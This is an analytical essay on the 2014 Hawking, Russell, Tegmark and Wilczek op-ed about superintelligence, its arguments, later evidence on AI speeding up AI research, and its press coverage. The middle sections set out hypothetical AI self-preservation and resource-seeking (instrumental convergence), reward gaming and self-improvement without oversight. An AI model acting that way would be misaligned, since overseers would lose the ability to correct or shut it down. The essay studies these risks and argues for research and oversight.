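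Twelve years later there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and lists Israel among the opponents too. The op-ed was right to call this a near-term problem. The slow response is also discouraging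 for the rest of its argument, because autonomous weapons are much easier to understand than superintelligence and far more governments already want to restrict them.

The op-ed relies on *The Second Machine Age*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, for its discussion of economic upheaval. Its argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on that upheaval or on the weapons, but both give readers who think superintelligence is impossible some reason to care about AI.

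### From physical possibility to an explosion

The op-ed's safest claim is that physics allows machines to outperform the human brain. Brains consist of ordinary matter, and they had to evolve to be small enough to pass through a birth canal and to run on about 20 watts. It would be surprising if no other arrangement of matter could do better. The claim is about ability, not experience, so critics who denied that computers think at all would have to show that a machine needs thought in their sense to outperform people.

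The op-ed overstates its case when it says there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". Physics limits computation, for example through the speed of light and the heat that processors give off. It would be fair to say that nobody knows of a limit at the human level.

The physical possibility of superintelligence also doesn't establish when it will be built or how likely that is. A tunnel under the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody is building one. Russell quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that success would take between five and 500 years. In 2022, Russell thought this was still true.

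When people were sure that the danger was centuries away, Russell liked to tell a story from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. Russell wrote in an essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists and other thinkers, that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good reason not to rule out a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that one is likely. I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and he was as clearly wrong as Rutherford.

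Whether Good's intelligence explosion follows also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which the op-ed does not discuss. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as an open question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment".

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a machine's first redesign makes it 10 per cent more able, and that each later percentage gain is *k* times the one before. If the machine starts with an ability of 1, its ability after *n* redesigns is

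(1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1*k*) × (1 + 0.1*k*²) × … × (1 + 0.1*k*ⁿ⁻¹)

| *k* | First five gains | Ability after 5 redesigns | Ability after 10 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 10% each time | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 1.5 | 10%, 15%, 22.5%, 34%, 51% | 3.12 | about 550 |

With *k* = 0.5, the machine keeps improving itself for ever but levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. With *k* = 1, its ability doubles about every seven redesigns. With *k* = 1.5, its ability triples within five redesigns, and soon afterwards the numbers become meaningless. The op-ed's premise that machines "could repeatedly improve their design" is true in all three cases, but only the last two look anything like an explosion. The op-ed gives no reason to think that *k* is 1 or more.

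Shrinking returns would not necessarily make people safe, though, because the machine's ability could still level off far above human ability without an explosion. If *k* is 0.9, ability levels off at about 2.7 times its starting point. If *k* is 0.99, the limit is about 17,000 times, although the machine would need hundreds of redesigns to get near it.

The calculation also counts redesigns, not years. Suppose that *k* = 1, that the first redesign takes a year, and that a machine works faster in proportion to its ability. The second redesign then takes 1/1.1 of a year, the third 1/1.21, and the whole infinite series takes 11 years. Physical limits would intervene before the end, but that would still be an explosion. If every redesign instead needs a three-month training run, however able the designer, ability doubles only about every two years. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on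 how long the steps that can't be sped up take, as well as on how hard the ideas are to find.

*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, collects some of the doubts people had about the returns. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might run into "a kind of wall" because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially, and thought the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Machines might then match human intelligence and know much more than people, but never become much more intelligent. Katja Grace, another researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. Brundage still thought an intelligence explosion plausible enough to deserve research. Given the evidence he had, he was right, because these doubts left it unknown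 whether *k* was below 1.

Giving a machine's ability as one number is also somewhat artificial. Russell points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He doesn't expect AI to overtake human intelligence at any single moment. But Good's argument only requires machines to get better at designing AI.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

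By late 2026 people were looking for signs of Good's loop in data from the AI companies. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) asks whether the loop in which AI improves AI is strong enough to accelerate if the amount of computing power stays fixed, which is nearly the same question that the calculation above addresses. Holding computing power fixed matters because the companies keep buying more hardware, and progress that comes from hardware is not self-improvement. A report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, persuaded him that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realised. He took it as strong evidence that AI would soon do all of that research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

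The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted even that, in a comment on the same report in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The writer noted that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI were now driving its own development, one would expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice. Instead, it seems to have sped up once at each company, and Anthropic may have benefited from the reasoning method later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures shows none. That measure uses a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of task that recent training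 has not concentrated on.

OpenAI's own figures look more dramatic. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

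This also has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect together and the company had spare computing power to use on it. The data can't show which explanation is right. An explosion would make the loss fall faster and faster, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, which can show only one change of speed. A few months of data after the change would be too little to settle the question anyway.

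Google DeepMind gave conflicting accounts of its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code; people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI clearly helps to build AI now, which it did little of in 2014, but it is still unknown whether each gain makes the next one easier.

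### Why would a superintelligence do harm?

According to the op-ed, superhuman technology might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. In mathematics, the prediction about researchers has started to come true. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how fast two very large matrices can be multiplied, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while new drugs and engines have to be tested in experiments.

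None of these powers explains why a machine would hurt anyone. A machine able to manipulate every leader on Earth might have no reason to do so. The op-ed moves straight from what the technology could do to whether people could control it, without explaining why they would need to. This is the largest gap in the argument, and readers may fill it with a motive from films, in which machines turn against people out of hatred or a wish for power.

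Russell already knew the argument that the op-ed leaves out. Two months earlier, according to GiveWell, he had talked about the difficulty of writing down acceptable goals and about Bostrom's "paperclip argument", in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into them. The authors presumably omitted it because they were writing a short article for the general public. Bostrom and Russell both supplied the missing argument within about a year.

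Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* rests on two claims, which Brundage summarises. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A being as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, because a machine will usually do better at achieving its goal if it continues to exist, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gets more resources. Together, these claims mean that a machine with a harmless-looking goal could come into conflict with people over the things it needs to achieve that goal.

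This shows how harm could happen but not that it is likely, because the orthogonality thesis gives no information about which goals engineers will produce. Russell addressed the likelihood of harm in his essay for Edge, where he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine can be very good at achieving its goal and still do something terrible if the goal leaves out part of what people value. He explained why such omissions matter in another contribution to Edge, reported in the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). When a goal depends on only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, if a machine runs a factory with the single goal of raising output, and dumping waste in the river raises output even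 slightly, it will dump as much as it can, because its goal does not include the state of the river.

Russell later stressed that this requires neither consciousness nor rebellion. People themselves would have given the machine its harmful goals. Brundage quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine ordered to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

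One objection is that nobody writes a goal into a modern language model. Its behaviour comes from training on an enormous amount of human writing, and it can describe human values rather well. Russell had listed such writing among his reasons for optimism, since it records what people do and how they feel about it. The objection weakens the paperclip story, in which the machine follows one crude instruction to the letter. But a machine can describe human values without having them as its goals. Training by reward also brings back the problem of specifying a goal, because someone has to decide what earns the reward, as Russell had told GiveWell. A machine may learn to get the reward without doing what its designers meant.

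Russell's own remedy was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. His 2022 article describes the "assistance game", in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to pursue it without knowing exactly what it is. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = +4, while letting the owner stop a bad plan has an expected value of 8 + 0 = +8. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain, and it shrinks if the owner often judges badly. Russell admits that people are irrational, disagree with one another and change their minds, so the method is a line of research and not yet a solution.

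### Who controls AI, and can anyone?

The op-ed's best-known claim is that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all. The long-term claim is sound if a superintelligence might have harmful goals, but if control is possible, the long-term impact would also depend on who has it. According to GiveWell, Russell thought that even a machine that only judged whether propositions were true would raise the question of which people or organisations should have it. In 2022 he imagined a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety features from a well-designed AI, and he was not optimistic about stopping such a person, given how badly the world has dealt with malicious software.

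Evidence from 2026 supports the authors' decision to leave the question of control open. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk is low largely because the models have limited capabilities, which the companies are working to increase.

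Some people inside the AI companies now express the op-ed's worry in almost the same terms. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because nobody can be sure that the machines' aims are good. This does not prove the danger is real, but it does show that Good's loop is no longer discussed only by philosophers and novelists.

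### The message from the aliens

Near the end, the authors imagine that a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it will leave the lights on, they write, yet this is more or less what is happening with AI. The Huffington Post's wording, which Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, is "text message".

The comparison is a good answer to people who think it is too early to worry. A distant arrival is no reason to wait if preparing might take just as long and a mistake would be permanent. Brundage similarly argues that even if highly intelligent machines are decades away, keeping them safe may be hard enough to justify starting now. The comparison also fits because the aliens' message contains no threat. People would want to prepare simply because the visitors were more powerful and their intentions unknown.

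But a message from aliens would show that a superior intelligence exists, that it is coming and roughly when. In 2014 nobody had comparable evidence about AI, so the case for preparing has to rest on the size of what is at stake. Russell accepted this in the reply that CSER reported, where he wrote that nobody has to prove the danger and that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all seven billion people then alive, the expected death toll would be seven million, and research that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 70,000 lives in expectation. This is enough to justify the op-ed's modest conclusion, but the same arithmetic would support work on almost any imaginable disaster unless the argument must also give some reason to believe in the disaster and in the value of early research. The op-ed gives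 little reason to believe in either, which is why the missing account of goals matters so much.

The comparison with aliens is also flawed because people build AI. Aliens would arrive with their goals already formed, and people could only guess at them. With AI, people choose how to train it, can test weaker versions before stronger ones exist, and can delay building the next one. This makes the problem easier than the op-ed's comparison suggests, but it also makes people responsible for the result.

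The power to choose when superintelligence arrives is less useful than it seems, because no single person or company holds it. In 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to help set a common pace. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to go beyond a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that this measure doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could keep to the limit and still build a much more capable machine. A company that made no such promise would also gain on the others while they waited. Hawking and his co-authors had called the development of AI an "arms race" in their second paragraph. Their comparison to an alien arrival omits this competition, since nobody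 on Earth would make money by getting the aliens here sooner.

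## How was the op-ed published, and how did the press treat it?

Russell had used the comparison with aliens before the op-ed, in a November 2013 talk to an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls the talk as the first time he presented his ideas on the subject in public. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives for ever, people learn to travel faster than light, superior aliens visit, or someone invents superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible.

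He then asked the audience to imagine that aliens had sent notice they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too mild a word for the reaction, whereas the reaction to AI was even weaker than "underwhelming" suggests. He finished by saying that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

### Who wrote the op-ed?

Both ideas went into the op-ed five months later, so Russell seems to have supplied two of its best-known passages. The op-ed left out his remark to the Dulwich audience that AI, unlike the aliens, is something "over which we have some say". That difference is the main weakness of the comparison and also a reason for hope, and the op-ed would have been better with it.

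Russell doesn't say in his book who proposed or drafted the op-ed. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, which excerpts a Washington Post article, reports that Tegmark "put together" the op-ed and lined up the other three. In *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview with Tegmark from that spring, Naff writes that Tegmark had "recently rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". Neither piece quotes Tegmark on how he did it. His tribute after Hawking's death in 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, doesn't mention the op-ed.

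Most likely, Tegmark organised the op-ed and Russell contributed some of the lines from his talk. We can only guess what Hawking and Wilczek wrote, if anything. The sentence about organising particles so that they compute better than a brain sounds like a physicist wrote it, but that doesn't identify the writer, since Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were all physicists.

Tegmark was also launching an organisation, the Future of Life Institute. The Week reports that 33 people met at his home in April 2014 to discuss existential threats from technology and decided to form it. The institute would have no paid staff, and Tegmark recruited famous supporters. Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board. Morgan Freeman, whom the op-ed's first sentence names as one of the film's stars, also joined the institute's board. The op-ed listed the institute among the few places doing serious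 research on the long-term questions, although it was so new that it can hardly have done any yet. The author note in The Independent does not mention that Tegmark had helped to found the institute.

Tegmark had already described the kind of publicity he wanted. In *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, an interview with Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, when Tegmark's book was new, he pointed out that people had learned to fear nuclear weapons partly from films such as *The Day After*. He thought people could learn a rational fear of AI from a horror film "less unrealistic than Terminator III", if organisations such as MIRI backed it with a "steady barrage of rational arguments". He also wanted more "opinion leaders" to understand the risk of extinction. He liked to ask why more people had heard of the singer Justin Bieber than of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who prevented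 a nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis.

*Transcendence* was a poor substitute for the film Tegmark had in mind, but the op-ed closely follows his plan, with a film to attract attention, an argument, and Hawking, then the most famous living scientist, among the signatories. Tegmark evidently understood that fame decides what people hear about, and it soon influenced the press coverage too much.

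### Two versions of one text

Russell dates the Huffington Post version to 19 April 2014, the Saturday of the film's opening weekend. The physician and author Deepak Chopra calls it an "April 14" article in his reply, *Why “Intelligent” Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*. The op-ed opens by saying that the film "debuts this weekend", which would also fit Monday 14 April. Russell's date seems more likely, because he co-wrote the op-ed and "April 14" may be a slip for "April 2014".

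Russell calls the op-ed a "review" of the film, though it never says whether the film is any good. He may not have seen the film when the op-ed appeared. He was living in Paris, where *Transcendence* would not open until June, and was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, called to ask for an interview about it. He watched it after landing in Boston on the way home, from the second row, and shrank in his seat when activists shot a Berkeley professor of AI. The film had opened in the United States on the Friday, before the call, so to see it before the op-ed came out he would have had to take the call, fly to Boston and reach the cinema within about a day. The op-ed contains no detail about the film that he could not have found in the plot summaries and reviews he had already read.

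The Independent published its version twelve days later, on 1 May. Three bloggers preserved parts of the earlier text. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), posted on 22 April under the op-ed's original title, has the beginning. Wei has the second half, and a 21 May post reproducing Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) has the original ending. The main differences between the two versions are as follows.

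| | Huffington Post, 19 April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" | A remark attributed to Hawking about the film and AI |
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing intelligent machines | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| The aliens send | "a text message" | "a message" |
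| Research goes on in | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| The Cambridge centre | "Center for Existential Risk" | "Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

Most of these changes look like routine newspaper editing, and none changes the argument. The Independent updated the first sentence and corrected the name of the Cambridge centre. Dropping "small" slightly weakened the complaint that hardly anyone was working on the problem. The longer ending made it clearer that the question was not only for experts and people in power, but "all of us" still covers everyone.

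The new headline mattered much more, because people see the headline and photograph first and often see nothing else. The original title punned on the film's name, used a technical term and named nobody. The Independent began its headline with "Stephen Hawking:" and followed it with a sentence in quotation marks containing the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" That sentence does not appear in the op-ed. The newspaper also ran a picture of Hawking and wrote in the caption that he thought people should take AI more seriously. The smaller type was fairer, since a line under the headline attributed the warning to "a group of leading scientists" and the notes at the end introduced all four authors.

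The Huffington Post was not blameless either. The web address of its version places the article under Hawking's name alone.

### What the press made of it

The first version seems to have attracted little attention outside the authors' own institutions. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a short notice from CSER in Cambridge, named all four authors and drew attention to "very plausible risks". MIT News listed the article among its professors' media appearances. The blogger who reposted the op-ed on 22 April mostly seemed amused, remarking that one rarely sees Hawking co-author an opinion piece, "especially one related to a blockbuster movie". The post replaced the passage on autonomous weapons and economic upheaval with an ellipsis, so its readers went straight from the warning that AI might be the last event in human history to the intelligence explosion.

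The technology sites picked up the second version. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* named the other three authors only in the text. TechRadar opened by wondering whether Hawking had enjoyed *Transcendence* and stated as certain that the film "got him thinking". The op-ed does not mention whether any of its authors had seen the film, and the best-documented thinking behind it took place in Dulwich before the film came out. The headline also nearly reverses the op-ed, which mentioned Siri only as an early sign of progress and did not suggest that it would take control.

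*Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design, was more careful. Its headline mentioned the co-authors, though not by name, and the article said that AI might be humanity's last event "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", quoting the op-ed's condition. The writer admitted not having seen the film.

The American business channel CNBC left out the condition in its headline, which The Week quotes as "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking." The authors had allowed for that possibility, but alongside the possibility of enormous benefits, and they argued that people could influence which came about. Someone who read only the headline would think Hawking expected disaster and wouldn't know that he and three colleagues wanted more research.

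A blog post of 5 May, *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Possible Dire Threat To Mankind* (2014), had a worse mistake in its title. The full title says that Hawking thinks AI "Might Be Humanity's Worst Mistake". The op-ed was a warning against complacency, and the mistake it describes is dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The authors never called building them a mistake, and they thought success might be the best thing ever to happen to humanity. The blogger's error is easy to make because "highly intelligent machines" and "worst mistake" appear within two sentences of each other in the op-ed's first paragraph.

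Chopra had the text in front of him but misread it in another way. He described the op-ed as the familiar story of machines that turn on their masters, and wrote that its authors thought computers were coming "dangerously close" to being able to do so. They had written nothing about machines turning on anyone and had given no date. They also had not explained why a superintelligence might do harm, so it is not surprising that Chopra used an explanation familiar from films.

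The table shows whom the various notices and articles put first, and what they chose to stress.

| Who wrote about the op-ed | Author put first | What it stressed |
|---|---|---|
| MIT News | Tegmark, of MIT | More spending on research into benefits and risks |
| CSER | Tegmark, then its other two advisers | "Very plausible risks" |
| Naff | Tegmark, his interviewee | The danger of stumbling into the singularity |
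| TechRadar | Hawking | Siri in control |
| Electronic Design | Hawking, "and coauthors" | Danger, but avoidable |
| CNBC, as quoted by The Week | Hawking | The end of mankind |
| Blog post of 5 May | Hawking | A dire threat |

Two more notices fit the pattern. Moss (2014), writing for Cambridge's philosophy faculty on 6 May, began with the three authors who advised the Cambridge centre and described the op-ed as "a call for more research". The following January, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) attributed the op-ed to "leading AI researcher Stuart Russell" and listed Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek in brackets as his co-authors. MIRI wanted to show that experts took its subject seriously, so Russell's was the most useful name to cite.

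The universities led with their own people, and the news sites led with Hawking, whom every reader would recognise. The universities also reported what the authors were asking for, though MIT News embellished it by adding money, which the op-ed doesn't mention, and a "robotic revolution", which it is hardly about. The authors complain only that there is too little research. None of the headlines that named Hawking alone mentioned the benefits of AI or the call for research.

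In the spring of 2014, writers used both "singularity" and "artificial intelligence", even when describing the same seven-paragraph op-ed. Naff explained it to readers of a humanist magazine as a warning about the "technical singularity", although the authors use the word "singularity" only once, when they credit it to Vinge. Most news headlines referred only to artificial intelligence.

### Why did the second version travel further?

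The headline, publisher and date changed between the 19 April and 1 May versions, but the text barely did. Its arguments and authors therefore can't explain why news sites wrote about one version and, as far as the surviving coverage shows, ignored the other.

The headline seems the likeliest reason the press picked up The Independent's version rather than the Huffington Post's. News editors could see at once that The Independent's article involved Stephen Hawking, while the Huffington Post's title sounded academic. The later articles also resemble The Independent's presentation more than the op-ed itself, since they too put Hawking first and the other scientists further down.

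The publisher may have mattered just as much. The Independent was a national newspaper that other journalists read for stories. The Huffington Post published many opinion pieces by outside contributors every day, and its version also came out on Easter Saturday. By 1 May more people had seen *Transcendence* or at least read the bad reviews. With only two printings to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed, and the dozen surviving notices are not a full count of the coverage. Both printings made the same argument, but few people noticed the Huffington Post version.

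Hawking's fame kept the subject in the news over the following weeks. In June the comedian John Oliver interviewed him for HBO's *Last Week Tonight*. Hawking told Oliver that AI could be a real danger in the not too distant future, because it could design improvements to itself and outsmart everyone. Oliver asked why he should not be excited about fighting a robot. "You would lose," Hawking replied. His answer made the point of the op-ed's fifth and sixth paragraphs more briefly and with more humour, but it brought the subject back to robots and fighting.

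Russell also had little control over how the press covered him. At a later meeting, whose rules forbade reporters to attribute remarks to those present, he loosely estimated that superintelligence would arrive within his children's lifetime, and added that this was "strictly off the record". *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, in Physics Today, recounts from his book that the Daily Telegraph published an article about his remarks less than two hours later, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. Since newspapers used the same images for Russell, who was far less famous than Hawking, Hawking's fame cannot be the whole explanation for how the press treated the op-ed.

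### The BBC interview of December 2014

On 2 December 2014 the BBC published an interview in which Hawking said that the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human ...". The remark became much better known than anything in the op-ed. Several AI researchers publicly disagreed with it within days, while few had publicly disagreed with the op-ed in May.

*Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* (Dowe, 2014) describes the interview as wide-ranging, and AI was not its main subject. Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and could no longer speak, was introducing new software that helped him communicate. It had learned from his earlier writing which words he tended to use, and it predicted his next word much as a smartphone does. AI came up because the software was a modest example of it. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*,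 a reply to Hawking, quotes an interviewer asking him how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence.

Hawking answered that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful, but warned that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The idea of machines redesigning themselves ever faster is Good's intelligence explosion, which is also in the op-ed, but the claim that people could not compete is new. The op-ed had asked whether people could control such machines, whereas Hawking now thought that machines would supersede people simply by improving faster. He still did not explain what the machines would want, which matters because a slow species doesn't necessarily die out when a fast one exists, unless they need the same things.

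Hawking's sentence is not much stronger than the one the four scientists had signed in April. They had written that success in creating AI "might also be the last" event in human history, and "could spell the end" also describes only a possibility. But his sentence left out their condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", which was the reason for writing the op-ed. Reports also gave little attention to his remark that AI had been useful so far, which he made with the help of AI.

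The press enjoyed that irony. The Washington Post ran a headline the same day saying that Hawking had "just got an artificial intelligence upgrade" but still thought AI could bring an end to mankind. The wording survives in a link on TRANSCEND, a peace-journalism site. The upgrade gave reporters a news event, which the op-ed had not, and broadcasters could play Hawking's synthetic voice.

The BBC interview was probably more successful than the op-ed partly because of its wording, since one frightening sentence from a famous man is easier to repeat than seven balanced paragraphs by four people. But the BBC's headline was that Hawking "warns artificial intelligence could end mankind", and CNBC had used almost the same words in its headline about the op-ed. If the wording had been enough, CNBC's headline should have had a similar effect.

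Two other differences therefore deserve more weight. First, Hawking had now given the warning himself, in an interview with a broadcaster that had a worldwide audience. In May, journalists had to get "Hawking warns" from an article he had signed with three other people. Second, the public had heard more about the subject by December. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and in August, as TRANSCEND notes, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". An editor could now place Hawking's remark in a series of warnings by well-known people, which had not existed in May. Hawking was also more in the news than usual, because *The Theory of Everything*, a film about his first marriage, had opened in American cinemas in November.

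These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same result. The timing, like Hawking's name in May, gave editors a reason to think readers would care. Dowe wrote that Hawking had "revived the debate", which implies that there had already been one.

A year later, The Week excerpted a Washington Post article that called the sudden prominence of the fear of AI "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change". That is fair for the spring of 2014, since no new machine appeared between 19 April and 1 May. But this doesn't mean the warning was empty, because publicity has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

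### The text's later life

Hawking reused a sentence from the op-ed in 2017, when he endorsed Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI. He wrote that "All of us—not only scientists, industrialists and generals—should ask ourselves" what they could do to improve the chances of a good outcome. CSER's *Life 3.0* reproduces the endorsement. It is the final sentence of the Huffington Post version, including the phrase that The Independent had cut, with a few words added about "future AI" and Tegmark's "thought-provoking book". Tegmark had put the op-ed together and may have written it.

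Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. Its chapter on AI repeats the warning that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could potentially be "our worst mistake ever", using the Huffington Post's wording rather than The Independent's. It also repeats the op-ed's comparison to a text message from aliens. Hawking's family and colleagues completed the book from his archive after he died, so they may have helped decide to reuse these passages.

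The science writer Michael Brooks, quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), found the chapter's remarks about AI "curiously prosaic". His example was the observation that AI could open up advances in every area of science and society but would also bring dangers. Most of the 2014 headlines had left out this balance, and Brooks's reaction suggests that this was because few people would disagree with it and it isn't news.

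A year after Hawking's *Brief Answers*, Russell wrote in the preface of *Human Compatible* that everything civilisation has to offer is the product of human intelligence. He added that access to much greater intelligence would be the biggest event in human history, and that he wanted to explain why it might be the last. The first idea is in the op-ed's third paragraph, and the others had been in Russell's Dulwich talk. Readers who had seen these ideas in *Brief Answers* could easily have thought Russell was borrowing from Hawking.

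## Who disputed the warning, and did its authors have the standing to give it?

Newspapers had presented the warning as Hawking's, so most of its critics replied to him. Among the better-known replies of 2014 and 2015, only Deepak Chopra's addressed the op-ed itself. The others responded to the BBC interview, Elon Musk or Bostrom's book, and often attacked claims the op-ed had not made.

A few critics objected to only part of the warning. Some doubted that a machine could keep finding improvements, and Kurzweil assured Hawking that people could handle the danger. Others rejected the whole warning, arguing that computers cannot think, that more immediate dangers deserved the attention, or that the people giving the warning knew little about AI.

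### Can a machine that understands nothing be dangerous?

In his reply, which Beliefnet also published, Chopra disputed the op-ed's sentence about arranging particles so that they compute better than a brain. He rejected four assumptions he found in it: that the brain is what makes people intelligent, that thinking is computation, that thoughts break down into bits of information, and that a computer with as many bits as a brain can compete with the mind. He did not believe that computation could produce will or caprice, which a ten-year-old shows by refusing a sandwich until someone cuts off the crusts. He also thought the meaning of "I love you" could not be a matter of information alone, because the words can be sincere, sarcastic or a spy's code.

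None of this is relevant to the op-ed's claim, which is about what machines can do, not how people think. Chopra nearly granted that claim when he wrote that bad intentions and sloppy controls might one day make supercomputers act "as if they are independent". Machines that acted this way would be a concern even if they had no plans of their own.

Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, knew the subject much better. His reply to the BBC interview, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, gives three reasons why no program will reproduce the whole human mind. The first is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding them. The second is his own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", which holds that if a robot had conscious sensations, consciousness would have to be everywhere,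 even in his cup of tea. Anyone who finds that absurd, he argues, should deny that the robot is conscious. He also cites the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians establish their proofs in a way that no algorithm can copy.

The Chinese Room and the pixies concern what a machine lacks on the inside, not how it behaves. Searle's thought experiment works only if the program answers correctly. A program that planned a military campaign equally well, with equally little understanding, could still win. Penrose's argument matters more, because it seems to limit what computers can do. But AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Maier describes a proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Penrose might reply that people find their proofs in some other way. He may be right, but then his argument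 doesn't limit what machines can do.

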